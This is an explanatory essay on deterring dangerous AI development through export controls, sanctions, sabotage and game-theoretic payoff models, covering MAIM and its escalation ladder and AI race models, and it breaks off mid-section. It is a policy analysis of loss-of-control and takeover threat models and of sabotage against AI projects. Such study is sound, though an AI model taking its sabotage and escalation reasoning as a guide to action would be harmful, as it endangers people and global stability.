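# Deterring Dangerous AI Development by Raising Its Expected Costs

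## What raising a determined actor's expected costs means

Raising the expected costs of dangerous AI development is an approach to AI governance for cases where nobody can reliably prevent that development. Its advocates worry that some governments, companies or groups want a powerful AI system so badly that laws and warnings will not stop them. They ask whether measures such as export controls, sanctions and sabotage could at least make the attempt slower, more expensive, riskier or more likely to fail. Most of the underlying ideas come from nuclear strategy and the economics of crime.

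A determined actor is a state, firm or group that values a capability so highly, or fears a rival having it so much, that ordinary penalties do not deter it. The expected cost of its attempt is the money and time the attempt takes, plus each possible penalty multiplied by its probability. If a company spends $1 billion on a forbidden model and faces a one-in-five chance of a $5 billion fine, its expected cost is $2 billion. If it values the model at $10 billion, it will probably go ahead.

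Even if nobody can stop a determined actor outright, higher costs can still keep it from starting or lead it to give up partway. If it carries on, it may finish years later, or it may run a smaller project on fewer chips and end up with a weaker system than it wanted.

An actor has to change its mind to give up or never start, but it can be delayed or held to a smaller scale against its will. A laboratory that is short of chips trains more slowly however determined its director is. The economist Thomas Schelling drew a similar distinction in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book on military threats, between brute force, which deals with an enemy's strength regardless of his wishes, and coercion, which works on his wants and fears. Coercion can work only if giving way would be less bad for the enemy than the pain he can expect for refusing. That condition is the one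 most likely to fail with a determined actor.

Coercion also gets harder once a project is under way. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) distinguishes deterrence, a threat meant to keep someone from starting, from compellence, a threat meant to make someone act or stop. It cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time, though the figure depends on how each scholar codes the cases. One reason is that a government that halts a running programme suffers the humiliation of backing down publicly, whereas one that never began can claim it never meant to. The same ambiguity makes successful deterrence very hard to count, since a government may have no programme because of a threat or because it was never interested.

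### Punishment, denial and cost imposition

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening harm beyond the act itself. Jail is the everyday example, although Schelling noted that jails can also serve to confine criminals. Success at confinement means many criminals behind bars, whereas success at deterrence means very few. His military example was the American threat to respond to a surprise attack by destroying Soviet society, which would not have stopped the attack itself.

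Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to securing a car so that thieves turn to an easier target. In military terms, it means placing enough troops in a threatened area to defeat an invasion. But a thief who wants one particular car does not move on to the next, and this weakness in the comparison matters for AI.

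The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished punishment from denial around 1960, and his *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) combined them in a single framework for deciding security policy. According to Mazarr (2021), in *Understanding Deterrence*, most classic studies since then have found denial more reliable. Troops on the spot are visible and show that the defender values the place, while an aggressor can always persuade itself that the defender won't carry out a punishment. In the same volume, Freedman's *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* adds that punishment, unlike denial, requires an identified culprit. He also thinks deterrence works best with unambiguous red lines, meaning stated or understood limits whose crossing triggers a response. Identifying a culprit and setting unambiguous red lines are both harder when an AI project is secret.

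Cost imposition means making a rival's effort slower or more expensive without expecting to end it. A supermarket does this when it stays open until midnight, knowing that a smaller competitor must pay for a night shift to keep up. *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China* (Ekman, 2015) gives a military example, American bombers in the Cold War. In 1966 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, justified buying them partly by what they would force the Soviet Union to spend. The Soviet Union went on to field more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems and at least 15 major types of aircraft in response to the bomber threat, and one appraisal estimated the cost of the missiles alone at $120 billion.

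It is impossible to know how much of this the Soviet Union would have bought anyway. Ekman also reports that heavy Soviet military spending bought substantial numerical superiority in a wide array of capabilities, so the expense did not leave the country weak. He therefore counts imposing costs as a success only if the side that does it suffers less hardship than its rival. The rival may prevent this by finding a cheap countermeasure instead of competing like for like.

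The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, applies the same kind of reasoning to crime. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. This account explains crime by differences in people's benefits and costs, without assuming that criminals have a special psychology. An offence becomes less attractive when conviction is more likely, the sentence is heavier, or lawful work pays better. Lawful alternatives matter for AI too, since a country with dependable access to foreign AI services has less to gain from a forbidden project of its own.

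Denial also raises expected costs, by making an actor's spending less likely to achieve anything. If sabotage ruined half of an actor's training runs, each finished model would cost roughly twice as much, provided the actor could keep trying.

### The capabilities at issue and what building them takes

Much of the current debate responds to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the then head of the data company Scale AI. Their main concern is superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled one might dominate every other state, and would endanger them all if it lost control. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), picks out three nearer-term capabilities from the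 paper's appendix: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology (which could help someone make a biological weapon) and fully autonomous AI research. Automated research is included because it could produce the others. Hendrycks thinks the most credible path to superintelligence is thousands of AIs doing such research.

These capabilities are hard to prohibit. MIRI points out that frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, improve broadly, so a model trained to excel at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, and a foreign government knows even less. These difficulties are a large part of the case for acting on the inputs to AI development.

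Training a frontier model takes four inputs. Compute is processing power, mostly from specialised chips. Data is the text, images, code and other material the model learns from. Algorithmic knowledge is the methods, code and practical know-how used to turn compute and data into a capable model. Skilled people run the process and supply judgement that manuals don't contain.

Chips are the input governments can most easily control. Each chip is in one place at a time, so an inspector can count it and a customs officer can seize it, leaving its owner with one fewer. Production is also concentrated, with Taiwan at the centre. Hendrycks and colleagues liken chips to uranium in the nuclear age, and propose that states monitor shipments, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location.

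Knowledge is different because copying a method doesn't take it away from whoever had it first. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, in 2017. Laboratories around the world have built on it ever since, and no authority could have withdrawn it. Secrecy can slow the spread of newer methods, and some know-how spreads only when the people who have it change jobs, but each disclosure is permanent. A trained model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are also a file that can be copied, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to protect them from theft.

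The comparison with uranium is imperfect. A bomb of a given design needs a certain amount of fissile material, but the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance falls as methods improve, a trend known as algorithmic progress. A stock of chips that is too small for a dangerous project now may therefore be large enough later.

### Great powers, smaller states and non-state groups

Hendrycks and colleagues classify both terrorist groups and small pariah states as "rogue actors". Separating the two is helpful because a small state has territory, buildings and an economy that outsiders can reach, while a terrorist group may have none of these.

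Raising financial costs is the weakest way to deter a rival great power. Ekman argues that costs matter strategically only relative to the size of the economy that bears them, and a few extra billions for chips will not trouble a government that spends hundreds of billions on defence. Military action against such a state risks a major war. Biddle observes that a target will not yield if it expects to suffer whether it yields or resists. A government convinced that its rival will reach superintelligence first is in roughly that position, so it needs some assurance that the rival will hold back as well.

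A smaller state usually has to import its chips, and it cannot outspend the countries that oppose it. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine the United States, China, Russia and other powers warning such a state that they would treat any attempt at superintelligence as a threat to their own survival. They think even a leader who doubted the danger "probably wouldn't want to try their luck". That is plausible if the coalition exists, but small states have run this kind of risk before, including North Korea, whose defiance of international law Yudkowsky and Soares mention.

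A non-state group is more likely to obtain a model than to train one. It might download an open-weight model, steal a closed one, or misuse a commercial service. Such a group has little that sanctions can target, and its members can't be punished until someone identifies them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore aim deterrence at the intentions of superpowers, but for terrorists they focus on limiting what they can get. Those limits matter most before release, because once a dangerous model's weights are public, acquiring them costs almost nothing.

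If a state wants to restrain the companies operating in it, its courts can fine them or jail their managers. But MIRI warns that a government may let its firms continue for fear of hurting its own chance of winning the AI race, and outsiders then face the state as well as the firm.

### The instruments compared

Governments have at least seven instruments for raising an actor's costs, and these work in different places.

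| Instrument | Raises outlay? | Raises expected penalty? | Lowers chance of success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Yes: chips cost more and arrive later | Mainly for smugglers and sellers | Yes, while the shortage outpaces gains in efficiency |
| Sanctions | Somewhat, by cutting off finance and suppliers | Yes, this is their main purpose | Slightly |
| Criminal penalties | Slightly, through the expense of hiding | Yes, for people and firms within reach of the law | Only if arrests remove key staff |
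| Secrecy about methods and weights | Yes: the actor must rediscover or steal them | No | Yes, especially for groups unable to train a model |
| Sabotage | Yes, through repairs and repeated work | Little, unless attacks spread beyond the project | Yes, but delay is likelier than failure |
| Military strikes | Yes: the actor must rebuild | Yes, if they threaten wider war | Yes, if they reach enough of the hardware |
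| Research bans | Yes: work continues in hiding, with fewer colleagues | Yes, where somebody enforces them | Yes, by slowing the flow of new methods |

Whether an action is denial or punishment can depend on its target. Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an order in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, but MIRI notes that the proposal also allows for escalation to assets unconnected with AI, which is punishment and carries a greater danger of a spiral. Covert sabotage also cannot deter anyone who does not expect it. Biddle's everyday example of deterrence is the sign that advertises a burglar alarm. Without the sign, the alarm may still catch a burglar, but it cannot persuade him to stay at home.

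MIRI is probably right to doubt that delay alone would deter a state that believes world dominance is within reach, but delay can still be valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares, who would back a ban with military force as a last resort, suggest that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". The value of a delay of only two or three years depends on whether anyone uses the time to make AI safer or to reach an agreement. Such a delay could do harm if it held back a careful developer while a reckless one caught up.

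None of the seven instruments changes what an actor stands to gain by succeeding. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless government might accept a 5 percent chance of killing everyone for a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power. They expect the same government to stop once it understands that the project would be suicide, and they would try persuasion before force. MIRI, more tentatively, suggests studying inducements and credible promises to share AI's benefits alongside the threats.

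## Formal models of when higher costs change a decision

A company that weighs an expected cost of $2 billion against a prize of $10 billion has left two things out of its sums. The attempt may fail, in which case the company pays the cost and wins nothing. Staying out also has a value of its own, which is good if the money could earn a lawful profit elsewhere and very bad if a rival then takes the prize. A simple inequality brings all this together. An actor proceeds when

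pV − C − qF > W

V is the value of the prize, and p is the actor's chance of winning it. C is the money and time the actor spends. F is the penalty for trying, and q is the chance of suffering it. W is the value of staying out.

The chance of success multiplies the prize because the actor collects V only if it succeeds. The actor pays C whether or not it succeeds, and sanctions can be as severe for a failed project as for a finished one, so C and qF are subtracted without being multiplied by the chance of success. Denial therefore takes most from the actors with the most to gain. Cutting the chance of success by ten percentage points lowers an actor's expected payoff by a tenth of V, which grows with V, while a $1 billion fine takes the same amount from every actor that pays it.

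### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that V is 1,000, p is 0.5, C is 50, q is 0.3 and F is 200, and that staying out is worth nothing, so W is 0. The expected prize is 500. Subtracting the outlay of 50 and the expected penalty of 60 leaves 390, which is more than W, so the actor goes ahead.

| Change | Expected payoff | Choice when W is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 390 | Proceeds |
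| Outlay and penalty both double | 280 | Proceeds |
| Chance of success falls to 0.1 | −10 | Stays out |
| Outlay rises tenfold | −60 | Stays out |
| Outlay rises tenfold, then falls sixfold | About 357 | Proceeds |

Doubling the outlay and the penalty does little because the outlay and expected penalty originally totaled only 110. Even if punishment were certain (q = 1), the actor would still expect to gain 250. To deter the actor with one measure alone, a government would have to lower the chance of success to 0.11, raise the outlay to 440, or raise the penalty to 1,500.

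All of these thresholds rise with the value of the prize, V. If V were 10,000, sabotage that left the actor a one-in-twenty chance of success would still give it an expected payoff of 390, the same as it had at the start. To deter the actor, sabotage would have to cut that chance to about one in ninety. Denial reduces an ambitious actor's expected payoff by more, but it also has to come much closer to guaranteeing failure. This is one reason critics of MAIM doubt that sabotage would deter a state pursuing world dominance.

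Real measures rarely change only one variable. A chip shortage raises a project's cost and, if the project ends up smaller, also lowers its chance of success. Hiding a project makes punishment less likely but adds to the expense.

Timing also matters, because money already spent no longer affects the decision. Suppose the actor starts when the whole project costs 50, spends 40, and then finds that the cost of the remaining work has risen tenfold, from 10 to 100. Finishing would still bring a net gain of 340, so it continues. The same tenfold rise before the project began would have raised the total cost to 500, and the actor would not have started. This is a reason to expect sanctions to work better before a programme starts.

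A high price can also exclude an actor without deterring it. Suppose a group has 300 to spend and values the prize at 2,000. At an outlay of 500 its expected payoff is 440, so it wants to go ahead but cannot pay. The group will look for a sponsor or something to steal, and threatening it achieves nothing while it cannot afford the project. If the outlay falls to 83, it will start at once, with an expected payoff of 857, too large for any ordinary penalty to eliminate. Until then, an outsider cannot easily tell it from an actor that has changed its mind, since neither has a project.

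### Falling costs and a growing crowd of buyers

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study published in August by the American policy research organisation RAND, starts from the last row of the table. Counterproliferation here means keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from untrustworthy actors. Sytsma argues that once somebody has demonstrated a frontier capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Each actor compares that cost with the capability's value to it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth the cost, so controls can weaken even if no government relaxes them.

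Suppose 100 organisations value a capability at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000, and a coalition of governments is willing to let five of them have it. When the capability costs 950, only five want it. When the cost halves to 475, 53 want it, and when it halves again, 77 do. Demand then exceeds the coalition's limit by 48 organisations after the first halving and by 72 after the second. In reality, most organisations probably put a low value on a dangerous capability, in which case the surge in demand would come later and be larger.

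Export controls and rules on cloud access (renting computing power over the internet) raise the cost of acquiring a capability. Sytsma finds that they change the calculation for actors near the adoption margin, for whom the capability is only just worth its price. In the example, a control that adds a tenth to the cost of 475 makes five organisations drop out and leaves 48 that still want the capability. The five had valued it only slightly above its original cost, while the organisation that values it at 1,000 still acquires it. A modest rise in cost therefore does not deter a determined actor, though it may make that actor easier to find by reducing the number of others seeking the capability.

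The coalition then has to hold back everyone in the gap, and the burden of enforcement grows with their number. Sytsma asks whether that burden eventually exceeds what the coalition can sustain. He concludes that a counterproliferation regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Preventing any one of the three is therefore enough to keep the regime going.

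Besides tools that raise acquisition costs, he recommends investing in enforcement whose own costs grow slowly as the number of actors to monitor rises. Inspecting every buyer doesn't fit this description, because each new buyer requires another inspection. Checks at a few chip factories or cloud companies would fit better, provided that buyers still depend on them.

Sytsma expects such controls, even when well enforced, to give governments time but thinks they may never achieve permanent containment. He wants governments to use that time for downstream safeguards, which act on whatever turns an AI capability into actual harm. For example, a model with expert knowledge of virology does not supply a laboratory or materials. Such inputs may stay scarce, and therefore governable, even after the models have spread everywhere. How long governments have depends on how fast costs fall, which is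 an empirical question.

The policy researcher Helen Toner gives similar advice in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, but is much more critical of the controls. She argues that a serious nonproliferation regime like the one Hendrycks and colleagues propose would be ineffective and would damage freedom, and she favors building up society's resilience instead. The main disagreement is over whether a few years' delay is worth the burden of enforcing it. Sytsma's argument supports the delay only if somebody uses the extra time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of decisions to keep a model's weights private, raises the same problem with giving defenders early access. Without good records, nobody can tell whether that access gave defenders a real head start or was a privilege that never led to better protection.

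Raising costs can also have the opposite of the intended effect. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models users who choose between channels society can monitor and channels it cannot, and examines when a change in relative costs works as intended, when it does little and when it makes proliferation worse. Suppose a monitored commercial service costs a user 20, and an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) costs 30 to run. A rule that adds 15 to the price of the service raises it to 35, so the user switches to the open-weight model, which nobody monitors. In the inequality, cheap lawful access raises W, and a badly aimed control such as this rule lowers it.

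Some users can do better still by copying a more capable model through distillation, which means training a new model on its outputs. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone, even ones that materially raise the cost of distillation, are unlikely to change the incentives behind it. The alternative is to develop the same ability from scratch, so the cost of copying can rise a long way before copying stops being the better choice.

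### When staying out means losing to a rival

So far each actor has chosen alone. W is no longer 0 for a great power that fears its rival will build superintelligence first.

Suppose the actor would lose 400 if a rival won. Cutting the actor's chance of success to 0.1 left it with an expected payoff of −10, and raising its outlay tenfold left it with −60. Both are better than −400, so neither measure deters the actor.

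This calculation contains a hidden assumption, which is that an actor that tries and fails loses only its outlay and any penalty, as if the attempt alone kept the rival from winning. It seems more natural to suppose that failure leaves the actor facing the rival's victory as well. The payoff of trying then becomes pV + (1 − p)W − C − qF, and the actor proceeds when

p(V − W) > C + qF

Fear of the rival now adds 400 to the value of success, raising it to 1,400. With a 0.1 chance of success, the actor weighs an expected value of 140 against costs of 110 and still proceeds, though narrowly. With the tenfold outlay, it weighs 700 against 560 and again proceeds. The conclusion therefore still holds after the correction, but the actor can now be deterred if its chance of success falls below about 0.08. Under the first version, it would have proceeded at a cost of 110 even with no chance of success.

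The other way to change the actor's choice is to reassure it. If it came to believe that it would lose less than 100 from a rival's victory, the cut in its chance of success would deter it again. The tenfold outlay would deter it again if it expected to lose less than 120. Reassurance can therefore work without removing all of the actor's fear, as long as the costs are already high. Reassurance alone would achieve little, because an actor with no fear still expected to gain 390 in the original example.

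### The suicide region

Fear of a rival becomes harder to manage if the technology might also destroy everybody. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first posted in December 2025) argues that this danger does not restrain the race by itself, though many people expect it to.

Tan's game has two equal players, and the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI, which he takes to be AI able to do every human cognitive task at superhuman speed) wins the whole prize. The AI is safe with probability s, which improves the longer the player spends on safety research. If it is unsafe, each player loses D, whoever built it. In the letters used here, the two payoffs are:

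- Deploying first: sV − (1 − s)D − C
- Coming second: −(1 − s)D

The loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever sV exceeds C, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose s is 0.5, C is 50 and D is 1,000. Each player wants to deploy first if the prize exceeds 100, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 1,100. Tan calls the range between those figures the suicide region. With a prize of 500, deploying first has an expected value of −300 and coming second −500, so a rational player deploys despite expecting a loss. Raising D to 10,000 moves the upper limit to 10,100 but leaves the lower one at 100, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone.

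The comparison with nuclear deterrence explains why. Tan assumes that in a nuclear stand-off a state that waits survives, because its ability to retaliate keeps the other side from attacking. Waiting is then worth about 0, so the cost of war no longer cancels out of the comparison between attacking and waiting. With the same numbers, a first strike would have to offer 1,100 to be worthwhile, and a more destructive war would raise that figure.

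The race gets worse when players think they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose a player thinks its AI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5. With D at 1,000, deploying first is worth an extra 100 to the player because it keeps the rival from deploying. That is more than the outlay of 50, so the player would deploy first even if the AI were otherwise worth nothing to it. Tan calls this extra value the saviour premium and thinks the heads of several leading AI companies reason this way.

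The cancellation depends, however, on the strong assumption that each player expects the other to deploy if it waits. With a prize of 500, both players would be better off if neither deployed, since 0 is better than −300, but this assumption excludes that outcome from the comparison. Tan defends this assumption as a description of a race already under way. He contrasts his model with one by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint becomes stable once the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first.

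Even a small doubt that the rival will deploy changes the result a great deal. Suppose a player thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that if it waits, its rival will wait too and nobody will deploy. Waiting then cuts the expected loss from catastrophe by a tenth. With D at 10,000, the prize needed to trigger deployment rises from 100 to 1,100, and it rises further as D grows. So a larger catastrophe does deter deployment, provided that waiting has some chance of averting it. Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning AI disasters short of extinction, will not slow the race, but they might if each side took such a disaster as a sign that the other would hesitate.

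A working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn applies related reasoning to companies. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that a firm may keep racing even when the expected value is negative, because a catastrophe would hit it anyway. They also find that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to go slower, which could not happen if the rivals' speed were fixed.

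Under Tan's result, raising costs can still deter deployment if only the player that deploys bears them. The outlay does not cancel, because only that player pays it, and doubling it from 50 to 100 doubles the trigger from 100 to 200. A penalty that falls only on whoever deploys unsafe AI also raises the trigger. Tan suggests that developers post collateral before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. By his equations, collateral of twice D (2,000 in this example) would raise the trigger to 2,100, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two players taken together.

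Tan acknowledges that no company or government could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller sums still help, and collateral of 200 would raise the trigger to 300. The penalty in his equations is also milder than the one he proposes, because the developer loses the collateral only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, rather than whenever it deploys without a certificate. If forfeiture were certain, collateral of only 1,000 would produce the same trigger of 2,100. The harder problem is finding an institution that could hold collateral from the United States or China and be able to keep it.

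His other remedy is to promise the loser part of the prize. If the winner must hand over half, coming first has no advantage, so nobody has a reason to hurry. Smaller shares do little. Promising a quarter raises the trigger only from 100 to 200, and raising it to 2,100 takes a share of almost 48 percent. It is hard to believe that a state would keep such a large promise once it had the means to dominate everyone else.

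### Cost thresholds for a leader and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar point but reaches a more hopeful conclusion, arguing that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. The paper is a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

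In the model, two countries each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing gives a country a better chance of beating a rival that pauses, but a country that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both. A country that wins after pausing has no chance of causing one. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers and note that such estimates are very uncertain.

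They work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be, compared with the benefit of winning safely, before pausing became the better choice. Let D now be the loss from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Let P be the country's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and let A be the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 if the loser gets nothing. As before, s is the chance that an AI built by a racing country is safe, here 0.85. The boost from racing, B, equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. If its rival pauses, a country does best to pause when

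D ≥ [A/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

If its rival races, it does best to pause only when

D ≥ [sA/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

The same two formulas apply to the leader and the laggard, with different values of P. With A at 1 and σ at 0.1, one of the settings that Roussel and colleagues examine, they give these thresholds:

| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses and D is at least | Pauses if its rival races and D is at least |
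|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal countries | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with a 75 percent chance of winning | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Laggard with a 25 percent chance of winning | 2.9 | 13.8 |

Two equal countries will race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each country pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Between those figures, each country does what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. A fourth outcome, Subversion, arises when one country is far ahead. For example, if the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses while the laggard races, and neither would do better by switching.

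The laggard is harder to persuade because it gains more from cutting corners. When the leader pauses, racing lifts the laggard's chance of winning from 25 percent to about 60 percent. When the laggard pauses, racing lifts the leader's chance only from 75 percent to about 93 percent.

A handicap that is too small to make a rival give up may therefore make it less willing to agree to a pause. Suppose two countries are level, and one uses chip controls to cut the other's chance of winning to 25 percent. By these formulas, the country that imposes the controls becomes readier to pause, because its threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.3, but its target becomes less ready, because its threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues do not include the money spent on racing or a penalty for it, and adding either would bring the target's threshold back down.

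The thresholds depend a good deal on the assumptions. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning, the first figure for equal countries would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. If racing carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 percent, that figure would rise to 2.9. A "moratorium" in this model is a pause by both countries, after which one of them still wins safely and collects the prize. A ban that denied superintelligence to everyone for decades would be worth less to both countries.

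The moratorium model's result differs from Tan's because a country that pauses reduces the danger, whereas Tan's players cannot avert a catastrophe by waiting. In the moratorium model, a careful country might win, and if its rival has paused as well, the danger disappears. Other analysts also think that catastrophic risk can favour cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time to a game between AGI rivals could create the conditions for cooperation. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

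### Cheating, and the time left to punish it

In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, Sytsma and Alvin Moon model what happens if a state agrees to pause and then cheats, which a one-off choice between racing and pausing leaves out. Two rival states first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state can comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret.

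A state that expects to suffer from any disaster it causes has some reason not to cheat. That fear does not deter a state that cheats in order to be first, and deterring such a state only works if its rival can detect the cheating. Detection in turn depends on domestic oversight, because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they have stopped.

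Punishment also deters less as AGI approaches, because a state that expects to win next month has little to fear from sanctions that would take years to hurt. This shrinks F in the inequality at the start. Sytsma and Moon think that just before AGI arrives, only measures tied to what happens afterward may still deter, and they advise states to develop these early. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both sides can see that nobody is close to AGI. But if a lagging state learns that its rival is about to succeed, it may deploy an unsafe system of its own rather than lose.

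### Values that nobody can observe

All of these results depend on numbers that no outsider has. Governments can estimate parts of C and F from the price of chips and the terms of sanctions, but they can't look up how much a foreign leader values AI dominance, how likely he thinks success is, or how much he fears coming second. Suppose an intelligence agency knew every number in the first example except p, which it could only place between 0.05 and 0.5. The actor's expected payoff would then be anywhere from −60 to 390, and the agency could not tell whether the actor would hold back anyway or go ahead even if its costs doubled.

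The right policy depends on why a state has no weapons programme, which is hard to tell from its behaviour. More threats might restrain a state tempted by what it could gain from the weapon, but a frightened state could take them as proof that it needs the weapon.

Deterrence also depends more on what the actor believes its chance of success is than on the true chance. If sabotage has cut the actor's real chance to 0.1 but it still believes the chance is 0.5, it will go ahead. The attempt will fail nine times out of ten, so the sabotage works as denial but not as deterrence. Such overconfidence is plausible because AI development is hard to predict.

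Roussel and colleagues try to get round the problem by looking for signs that governments see a rising cost in losing control of AI. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the American executive order on AI safety of October 2023, and the national AI safety institutes founded after an international summit in Britain that November. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't give a value for D for any government, and concern can recede, as it did when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Roussel and colleagues also concede that a state is not really a single player. Its leaders are also playing a domestic game, and a president with an election to win may care more about the next four years than about a catastrophe that might come after them.

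## Strategic analysis and exercises on threats to sabotage rival AI projects

Outsiders do not know how much Washington or Beijing would sacrifice to get superintelligence, so most analysts of sabotage reason from how states behave and how companies build AI. Many are responding to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025. They argue that a great power has to fear two outcomes. A rival might control a superintelligence and use it to get around other states' nuclear weapons, or it might lose control of one. They expect a threatened state to disable the rival's project before either can happen.

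The proposal's options form an escalation ladder. Covert sabotage is near the bottom, followed by open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and, at the top, wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of the proposal, thinks such a ladder gives the target chances to back down and lets an attacker who is unsure what will work try mild measures first.

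Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position, because each can sabotage the other's projects and has reason to. They also want governments to make the stand-off more stable through inspections, talks about red lines, and data centres built in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer people. The prediction and the plan need separate arguments, because states might sabotage one another even if it were unwise to base policy on that threat, and a sensible plan could fail if leaders never took the danger seriously.

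The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which any attacker expects devastating retaliation, but under MAIM a state acts first, before its rival's project is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, liken this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

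### A red line around automated research

Abecassis takes seven conditions for successful deterrence from the literature and applies them to MAIM:

1. The target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to do so is credible.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the target would gain.
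7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

He illustrates them with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Washington deliberately leaves its response vague, but the red line is the start of a large-scale attack, which would be unmistakable.

MAIM has no line that clear. Hendrycks's example is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he calls an intelligence recursion. He expects a recursion to take months and to be visible and easy to disrupt. Abecassis objects that this is the latest possible moment to react, because the same systems that write ordinary software could soon afterwards produce a weapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal, leaving almost no time to correct a mistake.

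Developers also approach the line gradually. If AI systems do a tenth of a laboratory's research one year and half the next, the laboratory doesn't cross the line on any particular day. Strategists call this salami slicing, because each step is too small to justify a response. Drawing the line earlier, at the training of models that could automate research, brings other problems, because developers can considerably extend a model's abilities after training by refining it or giving it new tools. A model that looked harmless when inspectors tested it may not stay harmless.

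Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something unconnected with dangerous AI until its rival allowed inspections, but he thinks that would be unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist such blackmail.

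Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never specified how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work.

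The power grid is not a strong example. Rivals may have left it alone for other reasons, and a national blackout is obvious, whereas automated research inside a company is not. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), offers a closer comparison. NATO countries do not specify what a Russian jet must do before they shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot.

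Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks fail to make the line clear, the first acts of sabotage will show the rival that it has crossed it. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM works even if nobody can trace the sabotage. A developer that blames a software fault for a ruined training run won't learn that it has crossed a line, and one that suspects an attack still has to know whose demands it must meet to stop the sabotage.

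### Judging how far a rival has got

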